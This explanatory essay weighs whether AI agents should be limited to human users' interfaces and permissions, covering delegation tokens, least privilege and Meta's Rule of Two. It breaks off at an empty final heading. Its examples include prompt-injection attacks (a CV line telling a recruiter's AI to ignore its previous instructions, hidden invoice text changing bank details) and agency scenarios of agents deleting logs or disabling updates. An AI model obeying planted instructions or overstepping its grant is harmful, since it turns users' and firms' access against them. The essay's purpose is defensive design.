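# Should AI systems be restricted to the same interfaces and permissions that humans have?

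## What "the same interfaces and permissions" can mean

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting in software or on the web, whereas a plain chatbot only answers in text. Agents query databases, edit code, fill in web forms and send messages. Most of the software they use was built when nearly every user was a person with a screen, a keyboard and an account in their own name. Anyone who builds, buys or regulates agents therefore has to decide whether an agent should use the same screens and have the same powers as those users, have fewer powers, or get its own means of access, which may allow more. Giving agents "the same interfaces and permissions as humans" can mean at least two different things, and an ordinary office task shows the difference.

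### One invoice, paid three ways

Dana works in accounts at a manufacturer. A supplier has sent an invoice for $4,200, and she asks an AI agent to pay it. Her login to the firm's accounting program lets her pay invoices up to $20,000. It also lets her add suppliers, change existing suppliers' bank details and look at the payroll.

Suppose first that the agent uses Dana's login. It opens the accounting program in a browser, sees the screens she would see, and clicks through to the payment, which the log records as made by Dana. It could open the payroll just as easily.

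Now suppose the IT department has set up a separate account for the agent. The screens and clicks are the same, but this account can only open invoices and pay them up to $5,000, and the payroll tab is missing. The log records the payment under the agent's account and doesn't include Dana's name unless somebody has set it up to do so.

The agent may instead work without a screen, sending a structured request through the program's API (application programming interface, the set of calls through which one program uses another) to pay a supplier $4,200 for invoice 1187. It sends a credential with the request, a piece of data that proves what its holder may do. This credential names both Dana and the agent, and works only for that supplier, up to $5,000, until 6 p.m. that day.

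The *interface* is how the agent acts, whether by clicking on a screen or sending an API call. A *permission* allows an account or program to read, change or trigger something. *Identity* is the name under which the agent acts.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for swapping one digital credential for another, distinguishes two of these identity arrangements, impersonation and delegation. When the agent borrows Dana's login, it impersonates her, and whoever receives the credential cannot tell the two apart. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and everyone involved understands that it acts for Dana, as with the API credential that carries both names. The standard also mentions parties that act only on their own behalf, and an agent with its own unlinked account looks like one of these to the accounting program. *The Attack and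 Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists still narrower identities, which exist only for a single task or session.

Impersonation can also be partial. Jones and colleagues allow for limits on its scope or duration, or even for a credential that works only once. An agent could therefore appear in the log as Dana but be able only to pay invoice 1187. Appearing as Dana and having all of Dana's permissions are separate choices, although they usually go together because handing over a password is easy.

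### Any interface can carry any permission

An agent that works through the screen can have more power than one that uses an API. In the example of Dana's invoice, the API credential allows only one kind of payment to one supplier, while the borrowed login also gives access to the payroll. If Dana is also the program's administrator, the borrowed login lets the agent create and delete other people's accounts just by clicking.

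Conversely, an agent that calls an API may hold far more power than any clerk because of how organisations manage programs' accounts. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), developers at most organisations create long-lived credentials for these accounts, embed them in configuration files, attach standing permissions and never review them. Delegation doesn't require an API either. *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (2026) describes a design in which a user has three agents with high, medium and low trust, and each can get its own temporary key to a website without using the user's login.

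The model's capability is another variable. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of research on agents, points out that a model can reason well and have no authority to act, and that a weak model can be given broad credentials.

An agent's interface does not logically determine its permissions, but actual products sometimes tie the two together in ways their users would not guess. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required the user's explicit approval for every action that fell under a permissions policy. Its agent mode, which drives a remote browser, gave users no way to set permissions for that browser and opened Gmail freely, so the same mailbox could be reached without the check that applied in chat mode. Zhu and Cai recommend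 using structured calls where these are adequate and screen control as a fallback, with the same policy applied to both, because otherwise the fallback becomes a way around the controls.

### How an agent perceives and acts

On a graphical interface (windows, buttons and pages that a user operates by looking and clicking), the agent works in a loop. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, sets it out in steps:

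1. The developer's program sends the model a task, such as paying an invoice.
2. The model replies with an action. Often the first one is a request for a screenshot.
3. The program performs the action on a real or virtual desktop and sends back the result, which for a screenshot is an image.
4. The model picks its next action from what the image shows, perhaps a left click 512 pixels across and 742 down, or a string of text to type.
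5. The program carries that out and returns the new state of the screen, and so on until the model stops asking for actions.

The model never controls the computer directly. It can choose from 17 actions, including scrolling, dragging, waiting for a page to load and zooming in on small text. It can also send several at once, such as clicking the amount field, typing 4200 and taking a screenshot. If one fails, the program is supposed to skip the rest, since text typed after a missed click may go into the wrong box. OpenAI's *Computer use* guide and Google's documentation describe essentially the same loop.

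The agent gets a picture of the screen this way and has to infer the rest. Zhu and Cai list several things that can change what a click does: which window has focus, the timing, the layout, a notification, or program state that the screen doesn't show. People handle these without noticing. Screen-based agents handled them badly for a long time but have improved greatly.

At a command line, where the user controls a computer by typing text commands, the agent works in the same loop but with text instead of pictures. It types a command that lists unpaid invoices, reads the output, finds number 1187, and types a second command that pays it. Programmers have worked this way for decades, but the command line is unfamiliar to Dana, so "the interface people have" is a vaguer standard than it first appears. Agents often get both kinds of interface at once. Anthropic's own starting example for its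 screen tool, for instance, includes a command-line tool and a text editor.

Through an API, the agent names an operation and supplies its details, so it doesn't have to find a button on a screen. The service can check who is calling and whether the details have the right form, record the request, and return a structured answer, such as "paid" or "refused because the amount exceeds the limit". Zhu and Cai note that a well-formed request can still be the wrong one. For example, a call that pays the wrong supplier the correct amount will go through.

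Programmers wrote most existing APIs for other programmers, but an interface can also be designed for agents to call. In *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) define such an interface by its structured inputs, explicit meanings and predictable execution. They want each function to be self-contained, with its side effects and ways of failing documented, so that an agent can combine functions without knowing the software's unwritten conventions.

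The categories overlap in practice. OpenAI also describes a setup in which the model writes a short script that reads a web page's underlying structure and operates the browser. The model uses the same website a person would visit, but through code instead of by looking at the page and pointing.

### What goes wrong when permissions follow the account

Most business software decides what to allow based on the user's account. After Dana signs in, the program checks whether her account has permission for each action she tries to take. This check doesn't depend on who or what is using the account. An agent signed in as Dana has *inherited permissions*, meaning it can do everything her account can do.

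That is much more than she asked for. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes a user's authority, which is everything the user may do, from a grant, which is the part of that authority the user hands to an agent for a task. An approval is a separate, explicit confirmation of one sensitive step. The survey also distinguishes what a tool makes possible from what anyone has authorised. The "change bank details" button on Dana's screen only makes the change possible. She asked for a payment, and the agent cannot tell from the button's presence whether she wants it pressed.

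*Least privilege* is the security rule that each actor gets only the permissions its task needs, so an agent that pays supplier invoices gets no access to the payroll. The rule is old, and few people in security dispute it. It is awkward to apply to agents because they choose their own path to a goal, whereas an ordinary program follows the one its programmers wrote. To check the $4,200, Dana's agent might look up the purchase order, or it might send the invoice to an outside document-reading service, which would disclose the firm's data to another company. Zhou and Zhang stress that permission for one path to a goal need not cover another. Somebody therefore has to either guess the agent's path and set its permissions in advance, or decide what to permit as the agent works.

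In *delegation*, a user grants stated powers to an agent that acts in the user's name. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), Alice lets her agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists more details that a delegation credential should specify, including the person, the task, the permitted tools and kinds of action, the places where data may go, a budget and an expiry. Dana's login specifies none of these except, in a sense, the person.

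The limits matter because agents are easy to mislead. *Prompt injection* is text planted in a page, file or message that an agent mistakes for instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. David C traces the weakness to how language models work. A model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and it has no built-in way to separate instructions from other content. OpenAI tells developers that only the user's direct instructions count as permission, not text on a screen. That is the right rule, but the model has to follow it, and Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes obeys commands in a web page or an image even when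 they conflict with the user's request.

A *confused deputy* is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The supplier's PDF might contain hidden text saying that the supplier's bank account has changed. If the agent updates the record, an outsider with no access to the accounting program has changed that record through Dana's login.

The term comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates code) that had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive their debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it without failing any permission check. Hardy explained that the compiler had authority from both the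 company and the user, and had no way to specify which it was using at any moment. An agent that holds Dana's login while it reads a supplier's document has a similar problem, but Hardy could fix the compiler's design, whereas David C regards language models as "inherently confusable".

Giving the agent its own account does not solve this problem. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent relies on, then uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The agent in this scenario acts under its own identity, but its broad permissions still make the damage possible. Recording the agent's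 name in the log instead of Dana's would not narrow those permissions.

### Parity as a limit and parity as an entitlement

"The same permissions as a human" hides one more ambiguity, and it probably causes more talking past each other than the rest.

The phrase can mean parity as a limit, where an AI may do *no more* than its user could. Dana can't approve a payment above $20,000, so her agent can't either, even if the API would accept it. It can also mean parity as an entitlement, where an AI may do *whatever* its user could, and no one may give it less access for being an AI. Under this reading, because Dana can download her own bank statements, her bank shouldn't turn away an agent she sends to fetch them. This sets users against the owners of services, and courts have ruled in such disputes over agents using a person's account.

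A firm's security officer will typically accept the limit and reject the entitlement, wanting an agent to have no more access than Dana and preferably much less. The opposite combination is less common but coherent. A person could hold that users may send an agent anywhere they can go themselves, and also that a company may let an agent search every department's ledgers for duplicate payments, even though no single clerk can see them all. Someone who accepts both the limit and the entitlement wants the agent's permissions to match the user's exactly. The limit and the entitlement need separate arguments. Evidence that agents fall for planted text, for instance, counts against the entitlement but not against the limit.

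People take three positions on these choices. Some would have the AI act as its user, with the same screens and permissions. Others would give it its own identity and narrower permissions than the user's. A third group would build interfaces for machines, which may allow more than a person's screen does. The three groups disagree about how much human interfaces limit what an AI can do, whether permissions that are safe for a person are safe for an agent, whether people can supervise an agent as it works, whether the records show who did what, and who has the right to decide.

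## The case for treating an AI as its user

There are four arguments for having an AI agent work as its user does, with the user's screens and permissions. They concern what an agent is, what today's software allows, how organisations already control their staff, and how much power an agent could otherwise gain. A person can accept any one of them without the others, and they don't all support the same arrangement.

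### An agent is a tool its user operates

A spreadsheet program can open the files its user can open, without separate permissions of its own, and its actions count as the user's. According to the tool argument, an AI agent is another such program, so it should be able to see and do what its user can.

In *AI Agents Security*, Oren Eini applies this idea to companies that add agents to their own products. People can talk a model out of its instructions, so a company shouldn't rely on the model to keep one customer away from another's data. In Eini's "on-behalf-of" design, the company treats the agent as an outsider, even if the company built it, and gives it the same access as the customer it is serving. He compares this to a prison that lets a defence lawyer visit an inmate without assuming that the lawyer is on the prison's side.

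In his example of an online shop, the agent can fetch the current customer's invoices and read the whole product catalogue. It can learn whether an item is in stock but not how many the shop has, since a customer wouldn't see that number. To change anything, it has to call the shop's API, so its orders go through the shop's business rules, validation and audit trail. If a customer persuades the agent to look up a neighbour's orders, the attempt fails because the agent has no way to reach the data, just as it would fail if the customer edited the user number in a web address.

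Eini's agent has the customer's permissions but uses a different interface. It reads raw data that would make a poor web page for people, and it can go through years of invoices at once.

Treating an AI as its user works if the company has already limited what each user can do, and if those limits hold whether a person or an AI is acting. The company can then protect its system without having to make the model trustworthy, which nobody can yet do reliably.

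The agent can still harm its own user, as readers of Eini's post pointed out in the comments. One imagined people sharing a helpful-looking prompt with a hidden instruction to buy gift cards and send them to the prompt's author. Another noted that strangers write product reviews, so an agent asked to list only the drills with no complaints about overheating would read any instructions they had planted there. The comparison with ordinary tools fails here because a spreadsheet doesn't follow instructions in a stranger's product review.

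Eini replied by separating risk to the user from risk to the system. If a grandmother buys gift cards for a caller posing as her grandson, she loses money but her bank doesn't. If the same caller could fool a bank teller, the bank itself would be at risk. A hijacked agent with one customer's access can hurt only that customer. The API can also refuse some bad orders, such as alcohol for a customer under 18, even if the model submits them.

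This answer works for the bank but does little to help the grandmother. It also assumes that the user is outside the system. The reader who raised the gift cards responded with examples of users inside it, namely bank representatives, HR departments and developers with temporary access to live systems. Dana is another example, since an agent that misuses her access harms the whole firm. The tool argument is therefore strongest for customers, and it gets weaker the more an employee's account can do.

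### Software that only people can operate

Some functions have no API, so an agent can reach them only through a screen. AI companies gave this reason when they taught their models to use a mouse and keyboard. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* (2024) says that developers had until then built special tools to fit the model. The company now wanted to "make the model fit the tools", so that Claude could use existing programs as a person would. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the screen, mouse and keyboard as a "universal interface" that would let an agent handle the "long tail" of uses without a special connection for each.

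Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) gives filling in and submitting forms as an example of work that still requires a graphical interface. By April 2026 OpenAI had extended Codex, its coding agent, to every app on a user's computer. OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) mentions apps that don't expose an API as one reason a developer might want this.

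*Agent-Callable Feature Coverage* (Peng, 2026) measures how much software is out of an agent's reach without a screen. Peng defines a human-facing capability as a goal-directed function that a product offers people as a coherent unit of value, so "export video as MP4" counts but "click the export button" doesn't. For each capability, Peng looked for an official, stable and structured way for an agent to invoke it, such as an API call or a command. Having software click through the screen didn't qualify.

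The study covered 1,299 capabilities in 30 products. Agents could call 71.5% of them fully and 16.5% partly, but could not call the other 12.0%. Products usually have calls for creating, reading and changing ordinary records, while analysis, configuration and administration are more often available only on screen. In business software, for example, people often have to set up multi-step approval flows by hand.

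Peng also gave each product an overall score from 0 to 1. Each capability can get up to three points each for being callable, for having documentation that an agent can find and understand, and for safety features such as limited credentials, risk labels and requests for human confirmation. The product's score is the average of its capabilities' totals, divided by nine, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that agents can call half the functions.

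| Type of product | Median score | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tools | 0.69 | GitHub, 0.79 | Sentry, 0.65 |
| Business tools | 0.67 | Stripe, 0.77 | QuickBooks Online, 0.54 |
| Open-source, self-hosted | 0.55 | Outline, 0.59 | BookStack, 0.38 |
| Productivity tools | 0.51 | Slack, 0.61 | Notion, 0.35 |
| Creative tools | 0.41 | Canva, 0.52 | CapCut, 0.04 |

Screen-only functions are a minority in this sample, and many are in a few products such as the video editor CapCut, so these figures don't show that most software is closed to agents without a screen. But Peng included only mature, widely used products with public API documentation. A firm's in-house program or a small supplier's ordering site may have no API, so the share of screen-only functions across all software is probably higher, though nobody knows by how much. Peng also relied on experts scoring against a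 written guideline and didn't report how closely independent scorers agreed.

Agents often don't need the screen when a program has an API. Peng gave agents API access to ten programs, and the strongest model completed 56 of 58 tasks that the APIs fully covered. When the documentation listed only the API addresses, it completed 50. It completed none of 19 tasks that had no official API call, but Peng had told the agents to report such tasks as impossible, so that result was guaranteed.

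Peng concludes instead that software makers should add the missing calls. AI companies have moved in that direction too. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude first tries a connector (a ready-made link to a service such as Gmail or Slack), then a browser, and only then the screen. Fetching Slack messages takes seconds through the connector, but takes much longer and produces more errors through the screen. There is also a worry about priorities, since Zhu and Cai, reviewing work up to August 2026, found that the evidence that agents could take more kinds of action was better than the evidence that anyone could reliably authorise, verify or undo those actions.

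A defender of screen use can reply that some software still lacks the calls an agent needs, and that the makers of old or specialised software may never add them. OpenAI now recommends screen control in Codex for tasks where command-line tools and structured integrations aren't enough. That is a good reason to keep the screen available, but it doesn't justify confining an agent to the screen when a better route exists, or settle what permissions the agent should have.

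### The controls companies already have for staff

Dana's firm doesn't have to trust her completely, because she can't pay more than $20,000, the program logs what she does, and the firm can close her account in a minute. The institutional argument is that companies have spent decades building such controls, including spending limits, code review and sign-off by two people, and that these controls apply immediately to an AI in a staff role. It assumes that the controls work without relying on anyone's good character, and that software can apply them to any account.

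OpenAI (2026) built Frontier, its platform for running agents in companies, on this comparison. It looked at how businesses take on more people and concluded that "AI coworkers" need the same training, feedback, boundaries and access to the right systems. Frontier gives each one its own identity and explicit permissions.

Microsoft offers a type of user account for AI agents that lets organisations manage the agents' access much as they manage people's. An administrator can give the account a mailbox and a calendar and put it in the same security groups as staff. With Anthropic's Claude Cowork, administrators can set access by team, tool permissions by department, and spending limits.

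Software development is the best test of the argument because its controls are so explicit. A programmer proposes a change in a pull request, and colleagues review it before it joins the main code. According to *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), GitHub treats its Copilot agent like an outside contributor to an open-source project. When Copilot proposes a change, automated workflows, which may have access to secrets, don't run until a person approves them. GitHub already had this rule for outside human contributors, so it didn't need to create a new one for an AI.

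Sign-off by two people was harder to carry over because it assumes that both are human. Suppose a developer asks Copilot for a change, and the project requires one approval. If Copilot counted as an ordinary colleague, the developer could approve its work, and the code would go in without a second person reading it. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* sets out a special rule to prevent this. The developer's approval doesn't count towards the required number, so someone else has to approve. In effect, GitHub treats the agent and the person who asked for its work as one party.

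GitHub has since made some of these controls optional. In March 2026 it began letting administrators skip human approval for the automated workflows, because waiting for it slowed the work down. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes another setting, off by default, that lets administrators count Copilot's approval towards the required number. New changes cancel Copilot's approval just as they cancel a person's. But with the setting on, a developer's change in a project that requires one approval could meet the rule without a second person having read it.

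The larger difficulty is that controls on staff depend partly on people's limited speed and their fear of punishment. Dana can enter only so many invoices in a day, which gives her colleagues time to notice a mistake. She also knows that she could lose her job or go to prison if she invents a supplier. An agent faces neither consequence. A firm can suspend the agent's account, but it is far from clear that this deters the agent as the threat of dismissal deters a clerk.

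Defenders can answer that companies are using agents now and need a way to control them. Administrators already understand accounts and spending limits, auditors know how to check them, and a firm can add stricter rules as it finds gaps. This is a convincing reason to start with the controls used for staff, though they may not be enough.

### No more power than the user has

If an agent can never do more than its user, an attacker who takes it over gets one person's powers instead of the whole organisation's. Microsoft applies a version of this limit to agents in its identity system. An agent can read a user's email if that user or an administrator consents, but Microsoft blocks privileges that extend across a whole organisation or involve administrative control. As an exception, an administrator can explicitly grant an agent limited powers that an ordinary user couldn't grant.

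Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, has criticised how much access some AI agents need. In March 2025 she described an agent that books a concert for a group of friends. To do this, it needs access to the user's browser, credit card, calendar and messages. TechRadar's *Agentic AI has “profound” issues with security and privacy, Signal President says* quotes her as saying it would need "something that looks like root permission". On many computers, root is the account that can do anything.

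She was speaking loosely, as she acknowledged that July in an interview transcribed in Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* (2025). Not every agent technically has root access, she said, but all of them need very deep access across different applications. She objects to agents bypassing the barriers between those applications. Signal and an ordinary calendar app can't read each other's data, but an agent built into the operating system can get past such barriers. In Fortune's *AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging* (2025), she called putting agents there a "very, very dangerous architectural decision".

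Microsoft's Recall is an example of what Whittaker has in mind. In a talk transcribed in Learning Library's *Velvet Glove Coup*, her colleague Udbhav Tiwari explained that Recall, once a user turns it on, takes a screenshot every few seconds and stores the text in a searchable database. The database can include Signal messages. Encryption protects them on their way to the phone or laptop, but Signal has to decrypt them before anyone can read them, and software that captures the screen can then record them.

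Whittaker's criticism supports parity as a limit and counts against parity as an entitlement. It also implies a limit stricter than parity, because a Signal user can read all of their own messages, and an agent with exactly the user's powers could read them too. In *AI Agent, AI Spy*, Tiwari and Whittaker propose that developers be able to mark an app as sensitive, which would shut agents out by default, and that users be able to grant or refuse access app by app. Either measure can leave an agent with less access than its user. Whittaker also wants developers to be able to say "no, your agent cannot touch Signal", which could override a user who wanted the agent's help. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, over an agent that shopped through customers' accounts, raises a similar conflict.

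Her criticism also exposes the weak point of the argument that a user's permissions limit the agent. Employers have usually restricted what each work account can do, but the user of a home computer is often its administrator, so a rule that the agent may do no more than its user prevents very little there.

An agent that uses the screen as its user does may need more access than an ordinary app has. To control a Mac, Codex needs the system's Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions, which let it see and operate other programs. Anthropic asks users to approve each app before Claude controls it, but warns that no sandbox (a sealed-off area that limits the damage from mistakes) separates Claude from those apps. If Claude clicks a link in an email program, the link may open in Chrome even if the user never approved Chrome.

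Leaving a function off an agent's interface doesn't reliably solve the problem either. One of Peng's agents had to restore an old version of a page in BookStack, a program for writing documentation. The API had no command for this, so the agent edited the page until it matched the old version. It had an administrator's credentials, so its permissions allowed the edits. A limit has to apply to what the agent may change, because an agent can find another way to do what a missing function would have done.

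The defender replies that the user's powers are an upper limit, and nobody has to grant an agent all of them. An agent with less access can do less, as Whittaker said in the talk with Tiwari. When an interviewer asked whether she objected to agents as such or to how companies build them, she settled on how companies build them.

### One agent, two identities

The tool argument and the institutional argument can require different identities for the same agent. If the agent is Dana's tool, it acts on her behalf and the firm treats its work as hers, whereas an agent that is a member of staff needs its own account. Microsoft supports both arrangements and describes an agent with its own user account as a "digital worker" that "is actually a user". It recommends giving an agent its own identity for work that needs no particular person behind it, such as scheduled tasks and monitoring. The tool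 argument doesn't fit a nightly check for duplicate invoices well, since nobody is operating the tool.

The choice affects whether the firm's controls work. Suppose the firm requires two people to approve a new supplier. If the agent enters the supplier as Dana, the program can stop her from also being the second person. If the agent enters it from its own staff account, the program records two different accounts, and Dana can approve what she told the agent to enter. To prevent this, the firm needs a rule like GitHub's that ties the agent's work to whoever asked for it.

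Giving an agent its own staff account can also let users get around limits on their access. If the agent's account can open the payroll and Dana's can't, she may be able to learn her colleagues' salaries by asking the agent. The firm can prevent this by allowing only what both accounts permit, but that requires identifying Dana as the source of the request, which the agent's account alone doesn't do.

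## The case for giving AI its own, narrower permissions

An accounting program can apply Dana's limits to an agent only if the agent's credential names both the agent and Dana, the person it is working for. People who take the second position think every agent should have its own identity, linked to whoever it is working for, and only the permissions its current task needs, even when its user has more. Dana can change suppliers' bank details, but an agent paying invoice 1187 doesn't need to, so it shouldn't be able to.

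The accounting program can apply a lower limit to the agent than to Dana only if it can distinguish between them. A separate identity makes that possible, but it doesn't narrow the agent's permissions by itself.

### What six security agencies recommend

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the guidance with the hypothetical procurement agent, takes this position on behalf of six national cyber security agencies. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks of agents into five categories:

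- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than its work requires, like a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings instead of only those of the person asking.
- **Design and configuration:** the people who set up the system make a mistake. They might have it check permissions once, at start-up, so that it goes on trusting a component after an attacker has taken it over.
- **Behaviour:** the agent pursues its goal in a harmful way. Told to keep a system running as much as possible, it might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.
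- **Structural:** errors spread between connected agents and tools because each accepts what the last one produced.
- **Accountability:** several agents share a task, and afterwards nobody can easily tell which of them caused a mistake.

One of the agencies' scenarios shows why they emphasize privilege. A company uses an agent to install software patches and has given it permission to write to any file. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to, even though the employee is outside the privileged IT group.

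The agencies want developers to give each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates and make it a "distinct principal", meaning an actor that a system can recognise and grant permissions to. The organisation should keep a registry of its agents and deny access to any agent that isn't on it. Credentials should expire when the job is done, and the agent should prove its identity before every privileged action. It should get the narrowest permissions it can work with. If part of a task needs more, the organisation should grant the extra rights for that part and withdraw them immediately afterwards. An agent should never be able to change its own privileges.

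Some actions would still need a person's approval. The agencies' examples include resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They also want any request to delete logs held until someone has reviewed it. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, and the agent should have no say. They should base the decision on how likely and serious the harm would be and whether anyone could reverse it. A payment to a supplier can be hard to get back, so a cautious firm would probably require approval for Dana's.

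The agencies go further and tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this could stop an agent from paying the invoice at all. The advice reflects the judgement of people who deal with attacks professionally, but its scenarios are hypothetical and it includes no measurements of how much harm its controls prevent.

The case for narrower permissions also overlaps with the institutional argument. The agencies tell organisations to bring agents under their existing security frameworks, including identity and access management, monitoring and incident response, rather than treat AI security as a separate discipline. They add that governance mechanisms for people "do not always translate effectively" to agents. In practice, much of the difference is in what permissions are attached to and how long they last. Dana's permissions come with her job and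 may last for years, while the agent's would come with a task and might last ten minutes.

### How a delegated credential works

Most of the machinery for this already exists. OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar, lets a user give one program limited access to another. The token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues extends it to one party acting for another. With Dana's invoice, the process could go like this:

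1. Dana signs in to the firm's identity service, which vouches for her to other programs. The agent never sees her password.
2. She asks the agent to pay invoice 1187 and confirms what it may do for that purpose.
3. The agent proves its own identity with a secret key that nobody else has.
4. An authorisation server, the program that issues credentials, checks both proofs. It works out what to allow and issues a token, a short piece of digitally signed data. The token names Dana as the user and the agent as the actor. It also states which program will accept it, which actions it covers and when it expires, say 6 p.m.
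5. The agent sends the token to the accounting program with its payment request.
6. The accounting program checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the token covers the payment. Then it pays or refuses, and logs both names.

The language model isn't involved in the checks at steps 4 and 6. Planted text may cause it to request the payroll, but the accounting program will reject the request because the token doesn't cover the payroll.

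A stolen token could still be misused. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that anyone who obtains an ordinary "bearer" token can use it, much as anyone can spend a banknote they find. The same is true of an API key. One remedy for tokens is a protocol called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to the agent's secret key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

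Other extensions make permissions more specific. Traditional tokens describe access in broad terms such as "payments", whereas Rich Authorization Requests can include details such as an amount and a payee. Transaction Tokens, which are still in development, cover cases where one agent hands work to another. If Dana's agent asks a second agent to read the total off the supplier's PDF, the second agent should be able to open that file and nothing else. NIST calls for authorisation to be "attenuated as it's delegated", meaning that each handover can narrow the permissions but never widen them.

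The process is harder to apply when an agent works through the screen. A restricted account like the one in the invoice example stays open after the agent has paid the invoice, and it can be used to pay any supplier unless the accounting program offers finer settings.

### Three limits at once

What should the authorisation server allow at step 4? On this view, the agent may do something only if the user may do it, this agent may do it and the task needs it. In set notation, where U is what the user may do, A is what the agent may do and T is what the task needs:

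effective permissions = U ∩ A ∩ T

The symbol ∩ means intersection, the items that the sets have in common. Suppose the firm lets the agent search every department's ledgers for duplicate payments, which Dana can't do, but doesn't let it email anyone outside the firm. Paying the invoice properly would include searching for duplicates and sending the supplier a note that the money is on its way.

| Permission | Dana (U) | Agent (A) | Task (T) | Result |
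|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read purchase orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay invoices | Up to $20,000 | Up to $5,000 | $4,200 | $4,200 |
| Email suppliers | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Search all departments' ledgers | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Add suppliers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Change bank details | Yes | No | No | No |
| View payroll | Yes | No | No | No |

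The agent ends up with three permissions. It can't email the supplier because the firm doesn't trust it to write to outsiders, so Dana has to send the note herself. It can't search the other departments' ledgers because Dana can't, and she shouldn't gain access to them by asking an agent. It can't add a supplier because paying an existing one doesn't require it. For payments, the lowest of the three limits applies, so if the invoice had been for $7,000, Dana could have paid it but her agent couldn't have.

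Parity as a limit corresponds to the U column alone. It would have stopped the malicious employee in the agencies' scenario, who had no right to delete firewall logs and so couldn't have got the agent to delete them. But it wouldn't stop an attack through the PDF with hidden text saying the supplier's bank account has changed, because Dana is allowed to change bank details. The other two columns both block that attack.

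The rule can't stop an agent from misusing a permission the task needs. If the supplier bills for goods that never arrived, the agent can still pay the $4,200. One reader commented under NIST's post that permissions control what an agent can access but not how it uses that access.

The rule also needs adjusting when an agent has no user or several. A nightly check for duplicate payments has no user, so only the agent's and the task's limits apply, and the firm has to control who can read the results. An agent may also serve several people at once, which *Identity Management for Agentic AI* treats as a separate use case. If Dana and the warehouse manager share an agent in a group chat, the cautious choice is to let it post only what both of them may see, though this would sometimes frustrate them both.

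### Turning a request into permissions

An administrator can fill in the first two columns of the table in advance, but the third has to come from Dana's requests, which she makes in ordinary language.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by South, Marro and colleagues, addresses both this problem and how to prove whom an agent works for. Any program can claim to act for Dana, and a bank or shop that can't check the claim must either turn away honest agents or let in dishonest ones. South and colleagues therefore propose three tokens. The first identifies the user, and the second identifies and describes the agent. The third, the delegation token, links the other two and specifies what the agent may do and under what conditions. The scheme builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, a widely used standard for signing in, so services can adopt it without replacing their existing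 systems.

They also propose translating permissions that people express in natural language into formal access rules. These rules are useful because a language model may interpret "pay the usual suppliers" differently on different days, whereas software applies a list of suppliers the same way each time. People can also inspect the list before the agent starts work and audit it afterwards.

The translation can go wrong, for example if a model drafts the permissions after reading the supplier's PDF invoice, where hidden text could get "change bank details" onto the list. It is safer to finalize the list from Dana's request alone, before the agent opens the invoice, but then the agent can't use what it learns from the invoice to work out which permissions it needs.

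### Permissions that are dangerous in combination

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) starts from the fact that nobody can reliably stop prompt injection. Its aim is to limit what a successful attack can do, and it looks at three properties an agent can have during a session:

- It processes input that an attacker could have written.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

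Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of these at a time. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent. Meta drew on a rule from the Chromium browser's developers, who avoid combining untrustworthy input, a programming language prone to memory errors and high privileges in the same piece of code.

An attacker can steal data with planted text only if the agent reads the text, can access valuable data, and can send that data out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft, even if the model would follow the planted text completely.

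Dana's agent fails this test even after the intersection rule cuts it to three permissions. It reads a document from outside the firm, sees the firm's financial records and moves money. All three permissions are necessary for the task, but together they are what an attacker would want. The firm could remove one property by having the agent prepare the payment and Dana release it. Or it could keep the payment automatic and have an ordinary program check the amount and payee against the purchase order first.

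An agent that satisfies the rule isn't necessarily safe. One that reads strangers' messages and can post in public might spread an attacker's text without touching private data. An agent that reads nothing from outside can still delete the wrong records. Meta presents the rule as an addition to least privilege, which seems right because the two address different problems.

### How far the standards have come

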